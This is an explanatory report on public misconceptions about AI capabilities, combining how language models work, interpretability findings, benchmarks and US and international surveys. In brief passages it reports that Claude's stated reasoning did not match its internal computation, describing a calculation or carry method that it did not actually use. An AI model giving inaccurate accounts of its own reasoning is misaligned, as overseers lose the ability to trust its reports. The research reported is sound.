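# Public misconceptions about what AI can do, and their effect on support for safety policy

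## What the beliefs claim and how AI systems are built

Public misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI) are mistaken beliefs, common outside the field, about what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing. Some understate the systems' abilities and others overstate them. Governments are considering safety policy, meaning rules to limit serious harm from advanced AI. Examples include review before release, audits, liability and a slower pace of development. A voter who thinks the technology is fake or has already stalled may see little reason for such rules, though whether people reason this way is an empirical question.

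Four beliefs that understate what AI can do matter most here. One is that AI is a trick, in which a chatbot strings likely words together with nothing behind them. TechRadar's *5 common myths about AI tools, debunked* calls the most advanced models "essentially complex autocomplete aides" to correct readers who think too highly of them.

Another belief is that AI had to stop improving because it ran out of data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people have only written so much. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, an essay from about April 2025, accepts that the field seems to be "running out of language data pretty quickly", but concludes that researchers should find other data, such as video.

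Some people also believe that AI has reached a limit, whatever the cause. The Freethink essay reports a complaint from that spring that two very large new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, were only marginally better than their predecessors.

Finally, some people hold that intelligence needs a body. The Decoder's *The four big misconceptions of AI research* illustrates the idea with children who learn to count on their fingers. On this view, the adult brain still represents numbers using those finger movements, even when the fingers no longer move, and a system that never had fingers lacks the physical experience from which counting developed.

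All four draw on something true about how the systems work, so it helps to know how developers make one.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems people argue about have at their core a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes the common design. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Instead of writing rules by hand, engineers train the network by changing the weights a little at a time so that it makes fewer mistakes.

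Text enters the network as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, a token averages about four characters of English, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through the network, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network had given to that token. If the network gave it 56%, the penalty is about 0.58. If it gave it 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. The program shifts the weights so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on. Bengio and colleagues put the scale at billions or trillions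 of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. (The average penalty is the "prediction error" in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate it to a model's size, data and computing power.)

A network that has somehow stored the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas will predict the next word of many sentences better than one that has not. The training program keeps whatever lowers the penalty for poor predictions, so it tends to keep such facts, even though the penalty contains no explicit rules about facts, grammar or logic.

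Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can reflect which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Automatic checking matters to the argument about data because a model can keep making scored attempts after its developers have used up the text they have, though how far such attempts can replace human writing is a separate question.

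### One question, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. The model completed it with "Austin".

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through the network layer by layer. Some components process each token separately. Others, which engineers call attention, carry information between positions, so the numbers at the final "is" depend on "capital" and "Dallas". The network then gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these repetitions.

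A programmer can look at the probabilities directly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini has to finish a user's sentence. After "My least favorite TV", it gave "show" a probability of 56% and almost all the rest to "My", which would start the sentence over.

"It predicts the next token" accurately describes a model's output but doesn't explain how the network arrives at the probabilities. The model could complete the Dallas sentence in at least two ways. It could have memorised a near-identical sentence from its training text, or it could link Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin.

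Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model for the middle step. They identified features, patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts, and traced how these affect one another. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and those, together with features for "capital", promoted the output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento". The swap would not have had this effect if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, although the researchers add that a memorised shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

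Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment with a rhyming couplet that was meant to show that the model does not plan its rhymes. Instead, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Although the model outputs one token at a time, the computation behind a token can involve words that appear later in the text.

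The cases Lindsey and colleagues present are selected successes. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it works through a simplified replacement for the real model. They are also studying their own employer's product. They present the examples as existence proofs, which seems right. The Dallas experiment refutes the claim that the model only ever looks up sentences it has seen, but it gives little evidence of how often the model does more than that.

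### Extra computation, tools and tests

Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on improving models by letting them compute for longer before answering. What the industry calls a reasoning system first generates a chain of thought, which is intermediate text in which it breaks a problem into steps and tries out answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. A reasoning system still works by predicting the next token, but the tokens in its chain of thought become part of what it predicts from.

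Users may see little of this. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens that never appear in the visible answer, so a short reply can follow a long calculation. A chain of thought is also not always an accurate record of that calculation. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, its output sometimes described running a calculation, but they could find no trace of it inside the model.

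Developers can also turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal through actions. They add software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a command line. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the cycle repeats. Errors can pile up over many rounds. Bengio and colleagues, who describe systems up to about the end of 2025, mention that a pop-up advertisement could derail an entire task. At that point, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. They reached 80% success only on tasks that take about 25 minutes.

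Such figures come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a system can do. If the test questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory, and most developers do not track or disclose this overlap. Test conditions are also tidier than real work. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that an agent's code worked but still needed a lot of human repair before anyone could use it in a real project. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on how much computation the tester allows, so a system may fail a task that it could do under other conditions. It is therefore much easier to show that a system can do something than to show that it cannot. One clean success on a new problem is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot takes serious attempts with many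 different methods, and the finding holds only until the next model comes out.

### Capability, understanding and experience

In everyday talk about whether AI is "really intelligent", people confuse three questions: what the system can do, whether it understands what it is doing, and whether it experiences anything.

Capability, understanding and experience are separate questions, as a simple sum shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku can correctly add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. That is a capability, meaning something an AI system can be shown to do, whatever is true of its understanding or experience. Anthropic researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that fixes the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model describes carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. Two people could agree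 on all these findings and still disagree about whether the model understands addition, because one thinks a working method that is not a memorised table is enough and the other thinks understanding requires a true account of the method. There is also no agreed way to tell from the correct answer or the two paths whether the system has experience, that is, whether it is like anything to be the system.

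Popular writing often conflates consciousness with capability. Tom's Guide's *5 huge AI misconceptions to drop now* lists the idea that AI can think for itself as a myth. It says that AI cannot think, though it can reason and solve multi-step problems better than ever, and that it is not conscious, so fear of an AI takeover is mostly science fiction. That conclusion does not follow, because an agent that breaks into a computer network does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The Decoder similarly moves from the claim that human consciousness requires a body to doubts about whether intelligence could exist without one.

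### When a belief counts as a misconception

In this report, a belief is a misconception only if it contradicts something that people have measured or documented. Any other belief is a position on an open question, however odd or unfashionable it may look. A looser definition would make it easy to dismiss every opponent as ignorant.

Measurements go against the belief that AI progress stopped in 2025. In the spring of that year it was at least a reasonable suspicion, as the Freethink essay reports that language models had just scored 5% on the latest mathematics olympiad exam. In July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal result. The two results are not directly comparable, because the exams were different and the July systems were specialised or experimental. But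 Bengio and colleagues also report progress in programming, where agents could by then reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The claims that progress only slowed in 2025, or that it stopped in 2026, would need different evidence.

*AI Myths Debunked*, by Galanos, Bennett and colleagues, asserts a version of the belief that "language models do not truly understand", saying that AI systems "have no understanding of meaning or cause and effect". A high exam score would not contradict this, since a defender can reply that the score shows only capability. The Texas and California experiment is stronger evidence against the view, but the defender can still say that a network may combine internal patterns correctly without grasping what Texas is. That reply reflects a real disagreement about what understanding is, so the belief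 is not a misconception. The cruder claim that "language models can only repeat sentences they have seen" is a misconception, because evidence contradicts it.

The test therefore applies to claims, not to the people who hold them, and a single slogan can contain several claims. "It's just autocomplete" correctly describes the model's output. It is wrong if it means that the model can only retrieve stored text. Whether the model understands anything, which the slogan is sometimes meant to deny, is an open question.

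People also overestimate what AI can do. Tom's Guide lists the belief that ChatGPT is always accurate, and cites a study in which it was wrong one time in four. Bengio and colleagues warn that users trust false answers because the systems present them fluently and confidently. TechTalks' *4 key misunderstandings in AI* (2021) summarises a paper in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies that give even researchers a false sense of how close they are to human-level AI. The first is the assumption that success at one narrow task lies on the same scale as general intelligence. Using AI every day does not always correct overestimates. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks.

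## What surveys find the public believes

Pollsters often ask people how they feel about AI, and less often how they think it works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults about both, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The institute wrote mainly about attitudes but released its full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to work out what Americans believe about how chatbots learn and respond.

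### How people think a chatbot answers

Given four options for what chatbots mainly do, 86% of respondents correctly chose writing and answering questions with text. About 5% chose playing video games, another 5% controlling robots, and 4% managing spreadsheets.

Far fewer knew how the AI answers a user's question. Only 28% chose the correct explanation, that it guesses what words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

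Two thirds of the sample chose either the database view or the script view. Both views hold that the reply exists before the question is asked, which is close to claiming that a language model can only repeat stored text. The Dallas experiment contradicts that claim. "It's just autocomplete", a phrase people mostly use to belittle AI, is roughly the right answer to this question, but fewer than three in ten picked it. Explaining to the public that chatbots do more than predict words therefore answers an objection most people don't yet have, because they don't think of chatbots as predicting words in the first place.

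Among regular chatbot users, 27% answered correctly and 44% chose the database, which matches the whole sample within the margin of error. Some may have chosen the database because they had seen a chatbot search the web, as many now can, and fetching pages looks like a lookup. That mistake is more understandable than believing that a chatbot stores finished answers, but it is still a mistake, because the model composes its reply token by token from whatever it fetched.

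Some of the answers must also be guesses, because the four shares add up to 100% and no one was recorded as not knowing. A blind guesser has a one in four chance of picking each option. Only 6% chose the hidden human, so blind guessers made up at most about 24% of the sample and added at most about 6 points to the database answer. That leaves at least 39% of respondents who had some reason to prefer the database. But guessing is rarely blind. Someone with no idea how a chatbot works can still dismiss the hidden human as absurd and choose the option that sounds most like a computer. The survey data are not enough to distinguish that person from someone who has pictured a database for years.

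The survey also covered how AI systems learn to write. The best answer, that they read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, was chosen by 39%. A third thought that programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults did better on this question, while older people were more likely to choose programmers' rules. Only 28% correctly chose word prediction on the other question, so at least 11% of the sample must have known that AI learns from text but not chosen word prediction. They may think that the system stores the texts and looks things up in them.

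In an August 2025 survey, most Americans did not choose the answer that AI systems learn from text. People who don't know this can hardly believe that progress stopped because AI ran out of text data. That belief may be common among people who follow technology news, but it is unlikely to be a majority view in the country.

### Trusting a database, and underrating one

Mishra worries that the database belief leads to too much trust. If a chatbot retrieves verified facts, there is little reason to check them.

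The same belief can also make the technology seem less capable than it is. A database returns only what someone has put into it, so people who think of a chatbot as a database will not expect it to solve a problem nobody has solved before or write a program for a new purpose. They may also find warnings about dangerous AI capabilities hard to take seriously. The same person can make both errors, for example by trusting a chatbot on the dose of a medicine while dismissing the idea that it could break into a computer network.

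Both effects are inferences from the belief, not survey results. Mishra breaks the answers down by characteristics such as age, education and use, but does not report whether people who chose the database answer differ from others in how much they trust chatbots or what they think chatbots can do.

### Whether people know that AI makes things up

Mishra also concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. When the survey asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, 51% correctly answered that it produces false statements as if they were true. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. Among people who never use chatbots, 52% answered correctly, compared with 49% of users.

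This reading seems too harsh. The question tests whether people know a piece of jargon, and a person can know that chatbots get things wrong without having heard the word for it. Two months later, in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) used ordinary language to ask 2,519 US adults about AI errors. About 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 66% that it may give a wrong answer to a factual question. Just over half said they had personally seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, but only about 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating.

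People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, which could have inflated the first two figures. But Eom and colleagues also included false statements, and most people rejected them. Some 68% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, and under 9% agreed. More people believed that AI will always tell the truth if given a well-written prompt, with 18% agreeing and 51% disagreeing.

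The remaining 31% neither agreed nor disagreed that a good prompt guarantees the truth. When people can decline to take a side, many do, and far fewer hold the false belief than fail to give the right answer. If the Searchlight survey had offered a similar neutral option, fewer than 45% would probably have chosen the database answer, though how many fewer is unknown.

Eom and colleagues also found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce content such as text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed. This may matter more for safety than the database question, because a person who takes the statement literally has no reason to fear that a system will do something its user never wanted. But the statement is loose enough that a well-informed person could agree, because a language model does nothing until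 someone starts it, or disagree, because an agent takes many steps that its user never listed.

People can evidently doubt that AI is reliable and still think it dangerous. In the same survey, only 22% thought that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and only 26% thought that it can tell true from false. Nearly 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

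### What comes to mind when people think of AI

All of these answers were choices from lists or responses to prewritten statements. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked people to say in their own words what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, then sorted the replies into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction, including mentions of *The Terminator*, came next at 8%, followed by images and videos at 7% and generative AI or language models at 6%. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology.

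Only 3% thought of search engines when asked what AI is, while 45% chose the database from Searchlight's list when asked how AI works. The figures do not conflict, because the questions were different, but they illustrate a general difficulty with surveys of belief. People who volunteer a belief already held it before the survey, whereas those who pick one from a list may have formed it while reading the list and may not hold it for long.

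The figure for robots is also lower than one might expect after a century of films about them. Most Americans no longer associate "AI" with a body of any kind. None of the questions described here covers whether they think real intelligence would need one.

Public familiarity with AI has grown quickly. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey of 5,119 adults that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% now use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although the question changed somewhat in between. About a quarter use them every day. The most common use is searching for information, reported by 42% of all adults, which may help sustain the belief that chatbots look up their answers. If Searchlight's regular users are any guide, wider use will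 not by itself teach people how chatbots work.

### How common the belief in a stall can be

In Pew's survey, 63% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace and 2% said too slowly, while 16% were not sure. This is the survey's nearest evidence on whether people think AI has stopped improving, which none of the questions above covers directly.

People who think that AI has stopped advancing cannot consistently say that it is advancing too quickly, so they would have to be among the other 37%. Those disappointed by a stall would most naturally answer "too slowly", which hardly anyone chose. People who believe in a stall would therefore be a minority even of the 37%, unless nearly everyone who answered "about the right pace" meant that they were content with no progress. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that only a minority of Americans, and probably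 a small one, believe that AI has stalled.

The 37% is only a rough guide, because Pew worded its question on the assumption that AI is advancing and gave people who disagreed no option that said so. "Advancing" can also mean spreading. Someone who finds AI in her search results, her phone and her employer's software, and thinks all of it is bad, might well answer "too quickly" while believing that the underlying models have not improved in a year. To measure the belief that AI progress has stalled, a pollster would need to ask whether the best systems can do more than they could twelve months ago, and allow "no" and "don't know" as answers.

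In its poll *Artificial Intelligence*, the British-based survey company YouGov asked how capable AI will be in ten years compared with professionals in various fields. The question bears on the belief that AI's abilities have a ceiling.

| Task | AI better than people | About equal | AI worse than people | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 48% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
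| Creating software | 44% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 32% | 23% | 32% | 14% |

Only one respondent in seven expected AI to remain worse than professionals at translation, compared with nearly one in three for medical diagnosis. These shares are an imperfect measure of how many people think AI will stop improving. Some of those respondents may expect steady improvement that still falls short of a good doctor, while some of the rest may believe that progress has ended but that AI already translates better than people do. Still, the differences between the tasks suggest that people judge AI's limits one job at a time.

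### Public forecasts against expert forecasts

Forecasts show more precisely how much improvement people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

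Several of the survey questions concerned the time horizon, a measure used by the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon on software tasks was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The institute asked how long it would be by the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours, a full working day.

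| Median forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The public and the experts nearly agree about 2026 but diverge after that. The public's median answer has the horizon doubling in about eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3. The public then expects the increase from 3 hours to 8, which is 1.4 doublings, to take ten years or more, or roughly seven years per doubling. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but to about one doubling every three years.

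The typical member of the public in this sample does not think AI has stopped improving. The medians suggest an expectation of brief, rapid progress followed by a long period of slow progress, though that reading may be too neat. The two medians need not come from the same person, and people who have just read that the current figure is 1.5 hours will tend to give a near-term forecast close to it. The date for eight hours had no such anchor, and 2037 may mean little more than "not soon".

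On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December. It is too early to tell whether the forecast for 2037 is right.

The institute also asked, in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, despite the new AI systems released in between and the news about them.

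The same pattern holds over a wider range of questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, compares the two groups on 68 of the institute's forecasts. On questions about capability the public matched the experts in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert, for instance, thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public thought 10%. (The report's opening list of highlights puts the experts' figure at 80%, but its own text gives 18% and a gap of about 8 points, so the larger number is almost certainly a slip.)

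By the same arithmetic, the public expected faster progress than the experts on about a quarter of the capability questions. For example, the public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Yet the public's forecast of AI's 2030 score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 25 percentage points lower than the experts'. Consistent scepticism about AI would not explain both answers. It seems more likely that many people have heard of computers solving great problems but have never heard of FrontierMath.

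Expert forecasts are an imperfect standard for judging the public's beliefs. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts disagree widely, and that this disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, while each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Experts have also been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute said, based on results that arrived after the survey closed, that this expert was substantially underestimating progress. Where the public expects even less than the experts do, it is probably less accurate than they are, at least on benchmarks.

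Survey results depend heavily on wording, however. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. When pollsters used the term without defining it in 2023, about a third of American adults said that AGI already existed. Very few experts would have agreed. The public can appear to underestimate AI when the question is about hours of programming work, but to greatly overestimate it when the question uses a broad term that respondents must interpret for themselves.

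### Answers from outside the United States

Nearly all of these figures are American. An exception is *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), for which Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. They received 1,026 completed surveys, a response rate of about 25%. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

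Most Swedes (83%) expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 28% thought that AI would lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to place it more than 20 years away. More people, 34%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, which is odd because a machine that surpasses humans should also be able to match them. The wording probably explains this. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, and a respondent can easily imagine a machine that outwits everyone but can't do physical work.

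The phrase also makes it harder to compare the public with experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, but the institute's definition covered only mainly non-physical work. The Swedish 28% is also the share of people who said "will", while the experts' 80% is a probability. A Swede who thought the chance was 40% would have had to answer "will not".

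Fors Connolly and colleagues then used a statistical method to group their 2024 Swedish sample by the pattern of people's answers. Nearly half were optimists, and 42% were ambivalent, expecting both benefits and harms. The remaining 11% were sceptics, who expected little from AI in either direction. Only a third of the sceptics foresaw even medical advances, and none expected better living standards. This group is the closest any of these surveys comes to a count of people who think AI will have little effect. People with higher education had about two and a half times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and those who rated their own knowledge of AI as high also leaned towards optimism. The second result relies on self-assessment, which is an unreliable measure of knowledge.

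Expectations of AI can be much higher elsewhere. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025 and cited by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI products to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited about such products and more nervous. Over half of all respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but Ipsos did not test this. A person can expect AI to transform daily life and still believe that it looks up its answers in a database, so the survey doesn't show whether that belief is as common in Indonesia as in the United States.

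## The belief that AI only imitates intelligence

People have mistakenly seen intelligence in machines before. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented the Turk, a life-size figure seated at a cabinet. It appeared to play chess, but a strong human player hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. The Turk toured Europe and later America for decades and won most of its games.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA, which in its best-known form played a psychotherapist. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, applied the rule attached to it, changed "my" to "your", and printed the result as a question. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it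 in private.

In the Searchlight survey, 6% of Americans said a person writes each chatbot reply, which roughly describes the Turk, and 21% chose a script, which roughly describes ELIZA. Modern chatbots work differently from both. But ELIZA's users read understanding into its replies, and that mistake is easier to make with a more fluent program, so a good conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that it understands anything.

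### Form without meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has done the most to turn this suspicion into an argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns how each person usually replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

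Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. A system trained only on the words, they argue, sees one side of that relation and cannot work out the other. (Whether a system would need a body to see the other side is a separate dispute.)

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its famous name. Much of the paper concerns other risks of ever larger models, such as their environmental impact and the biases in poorly documented training text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because they see it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and without reference to meaning. The output looks coherent, they argue, because readers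 are used to text that someone meant.

Bender still held this position in 2026. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she explains that when people read, they automatically ask what the author must have believed and wanted to convey. They therefore can't help imagining a mind behind ChatGPT's text, she says, when there are only numbers. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that companies encourage the illusion, for example by having chatbots write "I" and by showing the moving dots that signal a person typing.

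What she says about readers is convincing, and ELIZA supports it. Her account explains why people would see a mind in a chatbot even if there were none, but it can't show that there is none, because readers would have the same reflex either way. The "only numbers" argument doesn't settle much either, since a weather forecast is also only numbers and is still about the weather.

People can accept the "stochastic parrot" metaphor without thinking language models are useless. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a February 2026 essay, calls the phrase a near-perfect description of the models, but also tells other sceptics to stop denying that millions of people find them useful. It objects that they are too useful to students who would rather not think.

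### Puzzles that fail when reworded

If a system only imitates reasoning, it should do worse when a familiar problem changes in a way that wouldn't trouble someone who understood it. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from a popular school arithmetic benchmark into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to more than 20 models. Accuracy was 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points lower than on the original benchmark.

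The researchers also gave the models math problems with an added clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered accuracy by 17.5 to 65.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

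There are good replies to this argument. The experiment had no human comparison group, and schoolchildren also learn that every number in a maths problem is there for a purpose, so some of them would probably subtract the kiwis too. Changing only the names and numbers lowered the score of GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, by just 0.3 points, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised the original questions. The model least affected by the irrelevant clauses was o1-preview, an early reasoning system, so a longer chain of thought may have helped.

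Still, the kiwi result is strong evidence that in 2024 a sentence most adults would ignore could mislead even good models. It shows that their reasoning was unreliable, but anyone claiming that they couldn't reason at all would also have to explain how they got other problems right, including new ones.

People who say that AI only imitates intelligence may mean that a model copies stored text, that it uses only surface statistics about which words go together, that it cannot reason, or that it lacks real understanding. These claims need different evidence, and someone can reject one and still hold the others.

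### Copying stored text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to do this with hundreds of passages. But models can't usually be answering this way. If only ten tokens made sense at each step of a 20-token sentence, there would be 10²⁰ possible sentences, ten million times the number of tokens in a training set of ten trillion. Most prompts and replies have never appeared before in exactly the same form.

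The parrot metaphor is consistent with this. A co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) has since written that language models are not designed to play text back verbatim, and that they "parrot" smaller spans according to how likely each is to come next.

Unsolved mathematics problems offer a harder test, because a model can't copy an answer that nobody has written down. The test only works if the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the website that listed them as open, objected that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful but wasn't evidence against copying.

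Bloom later helped to build a stricter test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. The system works without human help on a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives it one attempt and up to 72 hours for each problem.

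The paper covers five AI systems. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of 68 problems (3%). Epoch AI's list of solutions has since grown to cover 17 problems, but it includes solutions that people found without AI, so the total isn't a score for any system. At the end of October 2026, no model that Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. All the solutions appeared after that, so the models could not have memorised them in training.

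Solving two of 68 problems is a low score, and it gives little reason to expect AI to clear the backlog of open mathematics. But two solutions are enough to suggest that AI can do more than copy existing proofs. Someone might still find an overlooked proof in an old journal, as happened with GPT-5. That is less likely here, because Bloom chose problems that matter to mathematicians and had good reason to be careful after 2025.

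Lean settles whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE points out about earlier results from Astra. The Erdős problems are not the only evidence. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credits AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. It gives as an example the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

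In a TIME profile, Bender says that people can't expect a machine-learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data". Although the new proofs were not in the training data, the techniques they use very probably were, and a defender of the metaphor can fairly say that the model recombined them. But mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they have read about, and recombining techniques until every step is valid is very different from repeating text.

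### What predicting the next word requires

The claim that language models use only surface statistics is harder to refute, because a system could produce new sentences using only facts about which words tend to follow which. People who make this claim usually add that a language model only predicts the next word. That describes the pretraining task, but it leaves open what a network has to compute to predict well.

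Training a network to predict text can produce a procedure for addition, as well as stored facts such as the capital of Texas. There are about 800 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and very few of their sums appear on the web. A network that stored sums one by one would put a low probability on the right digits of almost every new sum and receive a large penalty each time. It would avoid those penalties if its weights carried out something like addition, because it would then be right on sums it had never seen.

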